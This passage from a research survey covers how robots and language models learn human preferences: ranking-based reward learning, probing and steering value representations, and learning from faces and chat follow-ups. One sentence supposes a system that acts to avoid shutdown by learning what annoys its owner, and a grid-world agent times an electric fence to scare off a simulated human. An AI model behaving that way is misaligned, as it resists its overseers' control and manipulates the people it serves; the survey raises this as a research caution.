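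To measure the distance between two videos, Tian and colleagues use optimal transport, which pairs up their frames so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. Suppose each video has two frames. The two first frames differ by 0.1 and the two last frames by 0.2, while the first frame of each video differs from the last frame of the other by 0.8 or 0.9. Pairing first with first and last with last gives an average mismatch of 0.15, compared with 0.85 for the other pairing, so the distance is 0.15. (In general, the calculation can also split a frame's weight among several others.)

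The same calculation then supplies the reward. The robot compares a video of its own behaviour with a video of the desired behaviour, and the better a frame matches, the higher its reward. There is no separate reward model to train, so all the preference answers can be used to train the encoder. But somebody has to provide videos of the desired behaviour, and the simulations used ten.

In one simulated task, a robot arm had to push two objects to a goal together instead of one at a time. With 150 rankings, the arm succeeded about 70% of the time, roughly as often as a robot trained on the true reward function. The other methods barely exceeded 10% with the same amount of training. Several of them also matched frames to the desired videos but used different vision encoders, so the videos alone can't explain the success. An ordinary reward model trained on the same 150 rankings focused on the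 robot's arm and the background.

The success rate fell to about 65% with 100 rankings, 58% with 50 and 45% with 25. The reward also worked on a different robot arm, although its correlation with the true reward fell from 0.59 to 0.47. In a simpler test world, the gap between this method and ordinary preference learning was much smaller. All of these rankings came from a program that knew the true reward function.

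In *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried the method on a real robot, using human rankings. The robot had learned three tasks from 100 demonstrations each, but it had picked up bad habits: putting its gripper inside a cup, crushing a bag of chips, and holding a fork by the tines. For each task, a person ranked 20 sets of videos to tune the encoder. The researchers then used the resulting reward function to generate 200 artificial rankings and retrained the robot on them. The table gives the share of 15 trials in which the person judged the robot's behaviour good.

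| Training | Cup | Fork | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Ordinary reward model, 20 human rankings | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Ordinary reward model, 60 human rankings | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Tuned encoder, 20 human rankings | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| No reward model, 100 human rankings | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

A difference of 0.1 is only one or two trials, so we can't say whether the tuned encoder did better than the 100 human rankings on the cup or the chips. But it clearly made better use of 20 rankings than the ordinary reward model did. This could save a lot of work, because Tian and colleagues needed about a day to collect 200 rankings for one task.

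### Learning from what people try out

Answering questions about triplets is a chore that people have to finish before the robot is useful to them. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) instead used data that people produce anyway when they customise a robot. They asked 25 people to design signals for Kuri, a small home robot that was helping them find things around a room. Participants chose screen videos, sounds and head movements to show, for example, that Kuri was searching or had found the item. The interface displayed up to 100 options at a time, each with a brief visual summary, and people tried out on the robot the ones that looked interesting.

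The method assumes that the options a person tried have something in common, and that the options they ignored do too. It forms triplets of two options from one group and one from the other, then uses them to train an encoder with the same triplet loss as before. Participants tried about 73 options each, and each option took an average of 9 seconds. When a different interface asked them to pick a favourite from three options, each answer took 27 seconds.

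The assumption is crude, because two sounds that someone ignored may be nothing alike, and the person may never have noticed one of them, as with the cheaper peanuts in Freedman and colleagues' example. People also tried options that had nothing to do with the signal they were designing, to see what the robot could do. But the encoder only has to make the next person's preferences easier to learn, not account for every click.

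To test this, Dennler and colleagues had 42 new people rank sets of five behaviours. For videos and sounds, the most accurate predictions came from an encoder trained both on exploratory actions and to reconstruct the original data. For head movements, that encoder was only as accurate as a random network.

The researchers also tried simpler reward functions, which add up weighted features, with five sizes of representation for each of the three kinds of signal. Encoders trained on exploratory actions performed best in 13 of these 15 comparisons, and in 12 of the 13, the best encoder had also learned by reconstruction. Exploratory actions therefore seem more useful when they are added to other training data than when they replace it.

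Head movements show why human data can help. A frightened gesture and an excited one may involve very similar joint angles, so an encoder that only reconstructs joint angles will place them close together, even though they mean quite different things to people. But people may provide less of this data over time, because those who already know a robot well have less reason to explore.

### Putting features into words

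Someone who says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" has named a feature that a robot might need many demonstrations to discover. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a system that uses a language model to edit the robot's list of features after such a correction. The language model first checks whether the existing features cover the correction. If they don't, it names a new feature, such as distance from the laptop, and writes code to calculate it. It may then broaden features, for example from laptops to all electronic devices. Finally, it removes features that seem irrelevant, such as distance from a wooden bowl. The robot still learns from demonstrations how much weight to give each feature.

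FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00 in seven grid-world scenarios, on a scale where 0 is the worst possible route and 1 is the best. In the scenario that required adding, broadening and removing features, it scored 0.99. A system that could only add features scored 0.69, and one that started with a long list of features and could only remove them scored 0.83. A system that asked the language model to rewrite the whole list at once scored 0.78. The researchers built each scenario around particular edits, so these scores show that FLEX can make those edits, but not how often people would need all of them.

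FLEX was also popular with 12 people who typed corrections for a simulated arm over five rounds, while the objects on the table changed. They rated it better at performing the task, understanding what they meant and avoiding unintended effects than the system that only adds features. Its advantage over the system that only removes features was statistically significant only for understanding what they meant. The researchers later combined the typed corrections with expert demonstrations on a real arm, and FLEX learned the intended reward function by the end of the five rounds.

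The participants corrected the robot to match preferences that the researchers had chosen, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. A language model can easily guess these preferences because most people share them. The paper acknowledges that FLEX works poorly for personal or surprising preferences. If the owner is protecting the laptop because it belongs to a friend, "electronic devices" is the wrong generalisation, and the friend's handwritten letter is still at risk. FLEX also ignores information about how much a feature matters. If someone says "Stay even further away from the laptop", it learns that the distance is relevant, which it may already have learned, but not that it should give the distance more weight.

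### Asking about what the demonstrations left unclear

A robot can also ask people which features matter. Merker and colleagues' robot looks for features whose importance is unclear from the demonstrations and asks about them by name. Features that people attend to vary less from one demonstration to the next, but how much variation is normal depends on the feature. The researchers therefore simulated demonstrations from people who attended to each feature and from people who didn't, and the robot checks which set the real demonstrations resemble more.

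If the laptop feature seems unclear, the robot says so and asks for more demonstrations. It then relies on each demonstration only for the features the person was probably attending to. It gives the laptop feature a low β in the original demonstrations and a high β in the new ones, and does the opposite for the other features.

In the study with 12 people, the small improvement from naming the unclear feature depended on this reweighting. When the researchers gave the same demonstrations equal weight, the robot's estimate got worse by 0.017. This may be partly because people who concentrated on the laptop were less careful about the other features, which varied more in these demonstrations.

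When Merker and colleagues applied the reweighting to all the demonstrations, including those from people who hadn't heard which feature was unclear, the differences between the conditions were no longer statistically significant. A real robot would have no good reason to do this, since it couldn't determine what those people had been attending to. Much of the benefit of asking about a feature by name may therefore be that the robot can use the name to interpret the answer. Naming the feature also helped people focus their demonstrations on it. Those who only watched the robot carry out its current plan often misidentified the feature it had got wrong.

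Participants didn't find the work significantly easier when the robot named a feature, and only five liked this approach best. Another five preferred to watch the robot's route first, which gave them something concrete to correct. The researchers had chosen the right feature for the robot to name each time, so only the simulations tested whether it could find unclear features by itself. The robot can also ask only about features already on its list.

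### One encoder for many people

People's preferences also differ, which is a problem for companies that have to test a robot before selling it. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, give the example of powered exoskeletons, which count as medical devices in the United States. Checking a separate way of walking for every customer would be very expensive, but using the same one for everybody would neglect people with unusual preferences. Their method sorts users into a few groups and learns one reward function for each.

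All the groups share an encoder, which learns from every user's data by predicting how the robot's state will change after each action. No one specifies which features matter. This keeps people's mistakes out of φ, but the features that help predict movement may not be the ones people care about. A laptop on a table has no effect on how a robot arm moves unless the arm hits it, so an encoder trained this way might leave the laptop out.

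Each user labels a set of short clips as good or bad. The program then alternates between assigning users to groups and fitting each group's reward function. Suppose someone has labelled three clips. Group 1's reward function gives these labels probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, and group 2's gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Multiplying these gives 0.504 for group 1 and 0.12 for group 2. If the groups were equally likely beforehand, the person belongs in group 1 with probability 0.504 / (0.504 + 0.12), or about 0.81. The program assigns them to group 1, but also gives their labels a small weight when it fits group 2's reward function. Without labels from outside the group, the reward function of a group with very few members might fit those members' mistakes.

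Kim and colleagues tested this on four simulated walking robots with 30 scripted users, who gave 50 or 100 labels each. Users were more satisfied on average with three or five groups than with one reward function for everyone or a separate one for each person. The least satisfied 30% also did better. Replacing the shared encoder with a plain neural network lowered average satisfaction across the four robots from 0.65 to 0.59 on a 0-to-1 scale.

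The scripted users cared about qualities such as steady posture and a regular gait. These depend directly on how the robot moves, so an encoder that predicts movement was likely to record them. Kim and colleagues have not yet tried the method with real people, who might care about qualities less closely tied to the robot's movement.

### Effort, prior knowledge and new users

These methods differ in how much work they require, who has to know the features beforehand, and whether anyone has shown that the results carry over to other people.

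| Method | Work for people | Who must know the features? | Tested on new people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity questions | 100 answers each from ten people | Nobody in principle, though the study explained them | Yes, by leaving out one person at a time |
| One feature at a time | Several guided movements per feature | The person teaching | A taught feature can in principle serve other users |
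| Tuned vision encoder | 20 rankings per task, plus demonstrations | Nobody | No, only on a different robot |
| Exploratory actions | About 73 options each from 25 people, as part of customising the robot | Nobody | Yes, on 42 people |
| Language edits | A sentence per correction, plus demonstrations | The person has to put the concern into words | No, only with new objects |
| Questions about unclear features | Three more demonstrations per question | The designer or a language model supplies the list | No |
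| Shared encoder and groups | 50 or 100 labels each from 30 scripted users | Nobody | No, all the users took part in training |

A thousand similarity answers would be too many to ask of one household, but a manufacturer could collect them from many customers, so that a new owner would need to answer only the preference questions. A typed correction suits a single home much better, because it takes a few seconds and applies to that home immediately.

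Sharing an encoder can be bad for people with unusual concerns. Suppose nine people in ten don't mind whether the cup passes over the rug. If two routes differ only in that, those nine will say the routes are alike, and training will move the routes closer together in φ. The tenth person does mind, but even many of their choices between routes will teach the robot little, because φ barely records the difference. Putting that person in a separate group won't help if every group uses the same φ. They could add the missing feature in words, by saying "not over the rug." Combining a shared encoder with language edits may therefore make sense, but none of these studies tried it.

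## Do models trained for other purposes already represent human values?

Language models learn from text in which people complain, apologise, give advice and explain their decisions, so they may have learned a good deal about what people value without being explicitly taught it. If so, a robot or chatbot could use such a model's representation and need far fewer questions and demonstrations to learn what a person wants.

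This hope combines two claims that are easy to confuse. One is that the model's representation contains information about what people value, and the other is that a more human-like representation makes values easier to learn. Either can be true without the other. A robot might group low routes together, as its owner does, but have no information about whether the owner likes them. Another robot's representation might contain that information, but spread across thousands of numbers in a way that doesn't resemble how people think.

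### Reading a frozen representation

Researchers look for information in a representation by probing. They take a trained model, leave it unchanged, and feed it labelled examples. The model turns each example into a long list of numbers h, its activations. The researchers then fit a simple readout called a probe, usually a weighted sum:

score = w · h + b

Training changes only the weights w and the constant b. If the score predicts the labels of new examples, the information was already in h. The readout has to be simple because a large neural network might compute the answer itself, so its success would reveal little about the original model.

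Shortly before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, researchers tried a very simple way to predict human judgements about wellbeing from one of OpenAI's embedding models, which turn text into numbers. People had judged which of two situations was more pleasant, such as buying a toothbrush with soft bristles or buying one that hurts your gums. The model represented each pair with 1,536 numbers. The researchers found the single direction along which these numbers varied most, and used the human judgements only to decide which end meant "more pleasant". Predictions based on this direction alone matched people's judgement for 73.7% of pairs. BERT-large, an older language model, scored 74.6% after training on all of the roughly 14,000 training pairs.

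The 73.7% figure is the best result from several models and seven ways of wording the input, so it slightly overstates how well the method works. Pleasantness is also only a small part of what people value. For example, someone who keeps a promise to help a friend move house would probably have a more pleasant afternoon doing something else.

### Reading preferences from game-playing agents

A system that never reads text might still learn what people want if it has to interact with them. Wichers (2020), in *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences*, tested this in a grid world where an agent earned reward by collecting apples. If it took too many, a simulated human got angry and began taking them back. The agent could scare the human off with an electric fence, but using it reduced the agent's reward, so the best strategy was to switch it on just before the human got angry.

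Wichers then trained a readout on 50 labelled examples to predict whether the human was content. The measure was the probability that a situation with a contented human scores higher than one with an unhappy human, so guessing would give 0.5. A readout from the agent's activations scored 0.93, the best single unit 0.88, and a network using the raw image 0.80. When the human's anger no longer reduced the agent's reward, the readout from its activations fell to 0.79. The agent apparently represented the human's mood only when the mood affected its reward.

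A later team tried the same idea in the video game Doom, where a simulated human attacked either the agent or another character, and the readout had to predict which. With 50 labelled examples, reading the agent's activations worked no better than reading the screen, and the team gave up on the approach. Neither game had much of a human preference to find, only a limit on apples in the first and a choice of target in Doom.

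### What recent language models contain

In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) looked for ten values, including equality, courage and curiosity, in six open language models with roughly 3 to 9 billion parameters. They trained a probe for each value on passages that discuss it in general terms. GPT-4o had scored every word in these passages from 0 to 6 for relevance to the value. They then applied the probes to stories about particular events. One story describes children who find a hidden diary in an attic and spend hours deciphering it. A good probe for curiosity should respond to this story even though the word "curiosity" never appears.

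In all six models, the probes responded more strongly to stories about their own value than to stories about the others. The models therefore represent something more general than the names of values. But this doesn't show that they represent how much a person values curiosity, or when that person would give it up for safety. Since the labels came from a language model, the result also partly reflects agreement between language models.

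Han, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, asked whether models also represent how values relate to each other. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges ten basic values in a circle, with compatible values such as benevolence and universalism next to each other and conflicting ones such as benevolence and achievement on opposite sides. The researchers had models answer 26,334 real user queries and used GPT-4o-mini to identify which answers expressed a given value. They then subtracted one group's average activations from the other's to get a vector for each value, as Fein and colleagues did for the biases of reward models. They did this once with no special instruction and once after telling the model to prioritise the value. The two vectors for each value overlapped only partly. In one 7-billion-parameter model, Han and colleagues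 extracted what each pair had in common, and the ten shared directions fell into roughly the arrangement that Schwartz predicted. The match was fairly close for his four broad groups of values and better than chance for the ten individual values. The researchers had not built this arrangement into their method, though it may well reflect how people write about values.

High accuracy can be misleading when one label is much more common than the other. In *GYROval* (2026), probes predicted labels on two cultural axes, sacred versus secular and obedient versus emancipative, with accuracies between 68.3% and 96.7%. Always guessing the more common label would have scored between 51.7% and 90.0%. The probes beat this baseline in all eight tests. However, each test had only 60 items, so a single item changes the accuracy by 1.7 percentage points.

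All these probes predict what a text is about or what attitude it expresses. Predicting what a person will choose seems harder. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) used pairs of chatbot replies in which a person had picked the better one. A linear probe on Ouro, a small language model, identified the person's choice in 61.5% of 8,000 new pairs. A small neural network reached 64.9%, and picking the longer reply reached 51.8%.

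An earlier version of Kirin's paper reported 95.2% accuracy for a network that took both replies as input together, but the test had always put the preferred reply first. When Kirin reran the test, the network's accuracy was 94.9% with the preferred reply first and 19.2% with it second. The effect of content can be separated from the effect of order by comparing the network's scores in both orders. Suppose a positive score means the network picks the first reply, and a pair scores 2.0 with the preferred reply first and 0.5 with it second. The network picks the first reply both times. Half the difference between the scores, 0.75, reflects the content of the replies, and half the sum, 1.25, reflects a bias toward the first reply. Counting only the content part, the network's accuracy was 64.7%.

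Kirin's probes needed two more precautions. Data from the same pair could not appear in both training and testing, and long conversations had to be shortened without cutting the end, because the two versions differ only there.

### Values, or talk about values?

Language models learn from what people write, and people may praise values such as honesty without practising them. A readout may therefore find what people say about values rather than the values themselves. The contrast between Kirin's weak result and the stronger ones from Zhang and colleagues is consistent with this worry, but it could have other causes. Ouro is a small model, and people often disagree about which reply is better, so no probe could predict every choice.

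Han and colleagues found signs of both kinds of information. Individual units in the part specific to instructed answers tended to respond to keywords, such as "warning" and "threat" for the value of security. In the part specific to uninstructed answers, units for achievement responded to mentions of personal projects, effort and setbacks, even when nobody mentioned achievement. These descriptions came from an automated method, so they are only a rough guide to what the units do.

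The vectors from instructed answers also shared a direction that didn't depend on the value. When Han and colleagues pushed a model along this direction, it got better at following unrelated instructions, such as which grammatical gender to use in a translation. So a researcher who finds the vector for "security" by telling a model to value security is partly measuring how the model follows instructions.

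A more direct test would use people whose words and choices differ, such as someone who says privacy matters to them but shares their location all day, and check whether the readout predicts what they say or what they choose. None of these studies did this. Even if the readout matched their choices, that wouldn't establish what they value, since someone can eat cake every evening and still want to be healthy.

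### From representing a value to acting on it

Even if a readout does find what people want, the system may use that information for something else. Wichers' agent represented the human's anger so that it could switch on the fence at the right moment. A system that acted to avoid being shut down would similarly benefit from learning what annoys its owner.

To find out whether a representation affects behaviour, researchers change it and watch what happens. This is called steering, and the simplest kind adds a multiple of some direction w to the activations:

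new h = h + α · w

Zhang and colleagues steered models along the directions their probes had found. Steering towards a value made the models more likely to choose an option that fitted it. For curiosity, that might mean searching for hidden treasure instead of going home safely. The models also became more likely to judge that a story was about the value. Their judgements of general passages hardly changed, probably because the models were already almost certain about those. The researchers had removed stories and decisions where a model leaned heavily one way, so the experiment shows that these directions can change a close decision.

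Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, studied models' own choices, which may differ from what people want. They repeatedly offered a model two tasks, recorded which one it completed, and calculated a score for each task from these choices. A linear probe predicted the scores of new tasks with a correlation of 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B.

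The researchers then added the probe's direction to the text of one task and subtracted it from the other. In Gemma, switching the sign moved the probability of choosing the first task from about 0.01 to about 0.99. In Qwen, the same methods had no comparable effect, even though its probe made better predictions than Gemma's. A probe's accuracy is therefore not enough to show that its direction controls behaviour.

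Gemma's direction seems to track whatever the current character favours, rather than anything like goodness. Without special instructions, the probe scored benign answers 4.52 points above harmful ones. When the prompt told Gemma to play an evil character, the probe scored harmful answers 1.15 points above benign ones. A probe on a separate text-embedding model didn't show this reversal, so the wording of the conversations probably doesn't explain it. A designer who used the direction to measure what is good for people would get the wrong answer when the character changed.

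Even when a concept affects behaviour, the best direction for detecting it may be a poor one for steering. Suppose one activation, A, rises by 1 when a statement is true but also varies with the topic, and another activation, B, varies with the topic in the same way but is unaffected by truth. The best readout is A − B, because the effect of the topic cancels out. But steering along A − B also lowers B, which only interferes with how the model represents the topic. Steering works better along the average difference between true and false statements, which raises A alone.

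*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compares a range of directions between these two extremes, each scaled to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the average difference than the best probe was. The concepts were truthfulness and sentiment, so we don't know whether values behave the same way.

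### Shifting a model towards preferred answers

Representation engineering can steer a model toward answers people prefer. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Preferences through Representation Engineering* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) identifies the pattern of activity inside the model that separates preferred from dispreferred answers, then shifts the model's activity toward the preferred side.

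They start with pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 had rated the answers, and train a language model on them with two opposite instructions, one asking for the preferred kind of answer and the other for the rejected kind. Then they run the same question and answer through this model under each instruction and subtract the activations:

v = h(preferred instruction) − h(dispreferred instruction)

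Since the question and answer are identical, the difference v comes from the instruction. Finally, they add a small set of extra weights to the original model and train them to reproduce the shift:

loss = ‖new h − (original h + α · v)‖

If an activation is 0.30 in the original model, v is 0.10, and α is 2, the extra weights should bring it to 0.50. In a variant of the method, one model learns from preferred answers and another from rejected ones, and v is the difference between the two models' activations.

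Liu and colleagues compared their method on a 7-billion-parameter model with ordinary preference training, including PPO, the usual algorithm for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and DPO, which trains directly on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. GPT-4 judged each model's answers to 805 prompts against those of an older OpenAI model.

| Training method | Answers preferred to the older model's | Average score on six general tests |
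|---|---|---|
| Imitating preferred answers | 73.5% | 55.9 |
| PPO | 44.7% | 56.2 |
| DPO | 83.7% | 56.5 |
| Representation engineering, two models | 87.0% | 56.6 |
| Representation engineering, one model | 87.4% | 57.3 |

Human judges also favoured the one-model version. It won 41% of comparisons with DPO, tied 38% and lost 21%. It won 88% against PPO, but PPO did so much worse than simple imitation that it may have been badly tuned, so DPO is the fairer comparison. These are small models from 2023, so the results don't show how the method would compare with preference training today.

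The method also did worse when Liu and colleagues skipped the first step, training on rated pairs, and relied on what the model already represented. So for this model at least, the existing representation could not replace that training.

Designers can also leave the model unchanged and use a readout from it as the reward function. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that a linear readout is enough to turn systems that process images and text into strong reward models. However, the readouts that predicted preferences most accurately weren't always the best at choosing among several captions. Retraining on the captioning system's own output improved the choices but lowered accuracy on the standard benchmark. Tien and colleagues found the same problem with robots, where reward functions passed their tests but failed when a robot optimised them. Wang, Gan and colleagues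 (2024), in *LRHP*, instead use activations to describe what a preference dataset encodes.

### Does a human-like representation make values easier to learn?

Imagine a robot assistant that takes someone's sweets and gets told off. We would like it to conclude that taking money is wrong too, without having to try it. It can do this only if it represents the two thefts as similar. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, worked out how much depends on these similarities for learners that judge a new action by its resemblance to known ones. In the simplest case, with two known actions, the prediction is

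score of new action = g · (y₁ + y₂) / (1 + c)

where y₁ and y₂ are the scores of the known actions, c is how similar they are to each other, and g is how similar the new action is to each of them. Suppose taking sweets scores −2, refusing to pay a taxi driver scores −1, and 0 is neutral. With c at 0.5 and g at 0.6, as the person sees it, taking money scores −1.2. A robot that sets g at 0.1 predicts −0.2, which is close to neutral, and may well try it.

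A mistake of the same size in c does less harm. If the robot sets c at 0 and has the right g, it predicts −1.8, which is off by 0.6, while the mistake in g made it off by 1.0. The theory therefore predicts that learning gets worse as the robot's similarities differ more from the person's, and that similarities between known and new actions matter most. The derivation relies on drastic simplifications, such as treating all the known actions as equally similar to one another.

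Wynn and colleagues tested this with 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or refusing to tutor a student who greeted another tutor. They asked 200 people to rate how similar the actions were. Another 200 people each rated the actions from 0 to 100 on one of ten scales: morality, fairness, honesty, integrity, loyalty, compassion, enjoyability, difficulty, and effects on social status and popularity. The researchers also obtained similarities from 20 language models and measured each model's representational alignment as the rank correlation between its similarities and people's. These correlations ranged from 0.06 to 0.40.

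Each learner used a fixed set of similarities from one model. It then played a bandit task, a repeated choice between options with unknown rewards. The learner made 1,000 choices from random selections of 25 of the actions, and after each choice it received roughly the score that people had given the action. Afterwards it chose among the other 25 actions without feedback. Any action that scored below 50 counted as bad.

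On the new actions, learners with more human-like similarities scored higher for nine of the ten values, with correlations ranging from 0.23 for enjoyability to 0.63 for morality. They also made fewer bad choices. For the tenth value, difficulty, the correlation was −0.24. Wynn and colleagues suspect that people don't share a view of difficulty because it depends on what each person is good at. As the theory predicted, similarities between known and new actions mattered most. For morality, the correlation was 0.77 when Wynn and colleagues measured alignment only on those pairs, and 0.50 when they used only pairs of known actions.

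The effect on harmful choices during learning was more mixed. The more aligned learners had higher average scores for all ten values, but for morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty they also made slightly more bad choices. Wynn and colleagues found that these learners chose more actions scoring just below 50 and far fewer scoring near 0. That may well be safer if one serious harm is worse than several trivial ones, but counting bad choices alone would make these learners look less safe.

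A correlation across 20 models could also arise because some models are better overall. Two further experiments make this less likely. When Wynn and colleagues gradually replaced a model's similarities between actions with people's, its learner improved on every measure. They also compared people's similarities with an artificial set in which two actions are alike if their descriptions have about the same number of characters.

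| Learner scored on | Similarities used | Average score while learning | Bad choices while learning | Average score on new actions | Bad choices on new actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | People's | 80.0 | 38 | 71.3 | 18 |
| Morality | Length | 44.1 | 594 | 51.6 | 438 |
| Length | People's | 70.2 | 72 | 48.3 | 476 |
| Length | Length | 80.4 | 31 | 44.3 | 531 |

People's similarity judgments helped the learner a great deal with morality, but the learner did better on length with similarities based on length. A human-like representation therefore isn't better for every task. In simulations, a learner whose similarities were too far from the right ones did worse than one that ignored similarity.

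These learners were much simpler than a modern chatbot. Nine language models also played the game themselves, reading the options and replying with a number. Most averaged fewer than one bad choice, so the task was too easy to show much difference between them. The scores were averages over Americans recruited online, and learning one person's unusual values might be much harder.

If human-like similarities help, designers may want to build them in. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) does this for vision models with AligNet, a method that fits them to human judgements of which pictures belong together. To test the models, the researchers asked people to pick the odd one out of three pictures, much like the questions Bobu and colleagues asked about robot routes. The best model agreed with people's choices 93.24% of the time, above the human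 noise ceiling of 89.21%, which is an estimate of how predictable people's answers are. A model can presumably exceed this ceiling by giving the most common answer more consistently than any one person does.

The fitted models' uncertainty also came to resemble people's, especially for distinctions between broad categories. Models trained on both pictures and text agreed with people less often. So fitting can make a vision model's similarities much more human-like, but the odd-one-out test doesn't measure whether the model then learns values more easily. A robot with such a model might group cups and laptops exactly as its owner does, but it would still have to learn that the owner wants to keep cups away from laptops.

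## What can be learned from reactions that were not meant as feedback?

A coffee drinker may wince without knowing it as a robot arm carries the cup past a laptop. Someone who asks a chatbot for a shorter answer probably isn't thinking about how it should answer the next user. These reactions take no extra effort, and people produce a great many of them while using everyday systems. But they are harder to interpret than a deliberate correction, such as a push on the arm, because a wince doesn't show what the robot should have done instead, and people who like or dislike something often don't react at all.

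### Reading faces

In earlier experiments, researchers asked people to teach a program with their facial expressions. For *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) told participants only that their reactions were being recorded for research. A smile can mean satisfaction, amusement or frustration, and people may react before an event as well as after it. So the researchers had a neural network learn what each expression means from examples, instead of writing rules for it.

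Their method has two stages. In the first, people watch a program perform a task whose reward function the researchers know. The viewers' pay depends on the program's score, so they have a reason to want it to do well. The researchers film the viewers' faces and train the network to predict from the video what reward the program has just earned. The network could also predict another "task statistic", such as whether an action was the best one available. In the second stage, someone watches a program that has no access to the reward function. The network estimates rewards from this person's reactions, and the program uses the estimates to improve its policy.

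Cui and colleagues train a network on the reactions of people whose wishes are known, then assume that the same reactions mean the same thing on other tasks. This is one way around Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, that behaviour alone can't separate what people want from how they act on it. The network's only input is the person's face, so in principle it can work on a task it wasn't trained on.

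The training task was a simple game in which a bus drives around a grid. The bus earns 6 points for picking up a passenger, and loses 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. Seventeen people watched three episodes each. The six researchers first tried to interpret the reactions themselves. They watched recordings of the reactions alongside a version of the game in which coloured squares hid the objects, then ranked the three kinds of object by reward.

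They scored the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. A ranking of three objects with two neighbours swapped scores (2 − 1) / 3 = 0.33, and guessing scores 0 on average. The researchers averaged 0.21. The best scored 0.57 and the worst −0.18, and only the best was clearly above chance. So the faces contained some information about the rewards, but most of the researchers couldn't make much use of it.

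An existing program first extracted head positions and facial muscle movements from the raw video, and the network used these to estimate the probability of each reward. The method then combined the estimates from a whole episode. Suppose that whenever the bus reaches a blue square, the network gives a probability of 0.5 to +6 and 0.2 to −5. One such reaction makes the square 2.5 times as likely to be a passenger as a parked car. Five of them make it about 98 times as likely, if they are independent. They may not be independent, since someone who finds the whole experiment funny will smile at everything.

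On new episodes with the same viewers, the network ranked the objects significantly better than chance (p = 0.0024). Cui and colleagues then had ten new people each watch a program that updated its behaviour from their reactions as it played. The program earned more than one that moved at random, a weak baseline, in nine of the ten sessions. In seven sessions, the reward function to which it assigned the highest probability at the end was one that leads to the best behaviour.

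The network, trained only on the bus game, also gave useful results on a different task. Fourteen of the original viewers watched a robot arm that was supposed to put only cans into a recycling bin, and the network scored how positive their faces looked during each clip. Cui and colleagues averaged the scores over all viewers to rank eight clips. This ranking correlated with the true one (τ = 0.70), though a robot in someone's home would usually have only one or two faces to average.

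The viewers also had nothing to do but watch, and they had money at stake. At home, the owner may be frowning at an email while the robot carries the coffee, and the robot would have to work out whether the frown was about the email or about what it was doing. Both tasks were simple, in that good and bad actions had immediate effects. Cui and colleagues warn that companies could misuse the method by filming people's reactions to adverts or political messages without their consent.

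Much of the more recent research on unintended feedback uses conversations with chatbots. A user's next message comes straight after an answer and often refers to it, so it is easier to tell what the user is reacting to.

### Learning from the next message

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two large collections of real conversations. Most of the conversations in LMSYS come from people trying out and comparing chatbots. Those in WildChat come from people who got free access to a chatbot in exchange for sharing their conversations. Liu and colleagues hand-labelled every follow-up message in 109 conversations. In WildChat, 30 of the 34 second messages contained feedback on the previous answer, compared with 43 of 74 in LMSYS. Most of the feedback was negative. Users rephrased the request, pointed out an error, explained how to correct it, or asked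 for something that was missing.

Praise was rare and could be misleading. Requests whose answers received praise were slightly more toxic than average, and Liu and colleagues found that some users praised a chatbot for complying with harmful requests. A system trained to repeat whatever people praise would learn to comply with such requests more often.

They therefore focused on complaints. They took requests whose answers had drawn a complaint and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new answers. In one version they gave it only the original request, and in the other they also included the complaint. They then trained two older 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate the new answers. The table gives the results for the WildChat data on two tests. MT-Bench has 80 fairly short questions written by researchers, while WildBench has longer, more complicated requests from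 real users.

| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew a complaint | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| The same requests, with the complaint visible | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint gave the best scores on the short questions but did worse than ignoring it on the long ones, where Vicuna ended up worse than before training. Mistral improved a great deal with every method, presumably because it was imitating a much better model. The LMSYS data gave the same pattern on WildBench, but only Vicuna benefited from the complaints on MT-Bench.

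Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that complaints may help with easy tasks but not with hard ones. The second is that WildBench requests are usually clear and detailed, and a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow such requests less closely. For example, if one user complains that an answer is too short, training on a longer answer could make the model write at length for the next user, who asked for one paragraph. A reward model's judgements on the LMSYS data are consistent with the second explanation. Given only the original request, it preferred the answer written with the complaint in just 19% of cases. Given the complaint as well, it preferred that answer in 48% of cases.

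### Comparing the model with and without the complaint

A chatbot can often correct an answer once the user has complained. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) uses this ability to train the model without a stronger model, a reward model or any new answers. In distillation, one model learns to match another model's predictions. In the paper's method, called self-distillation, the model learns to match the predictions it makes when it has also seen the user's next message.

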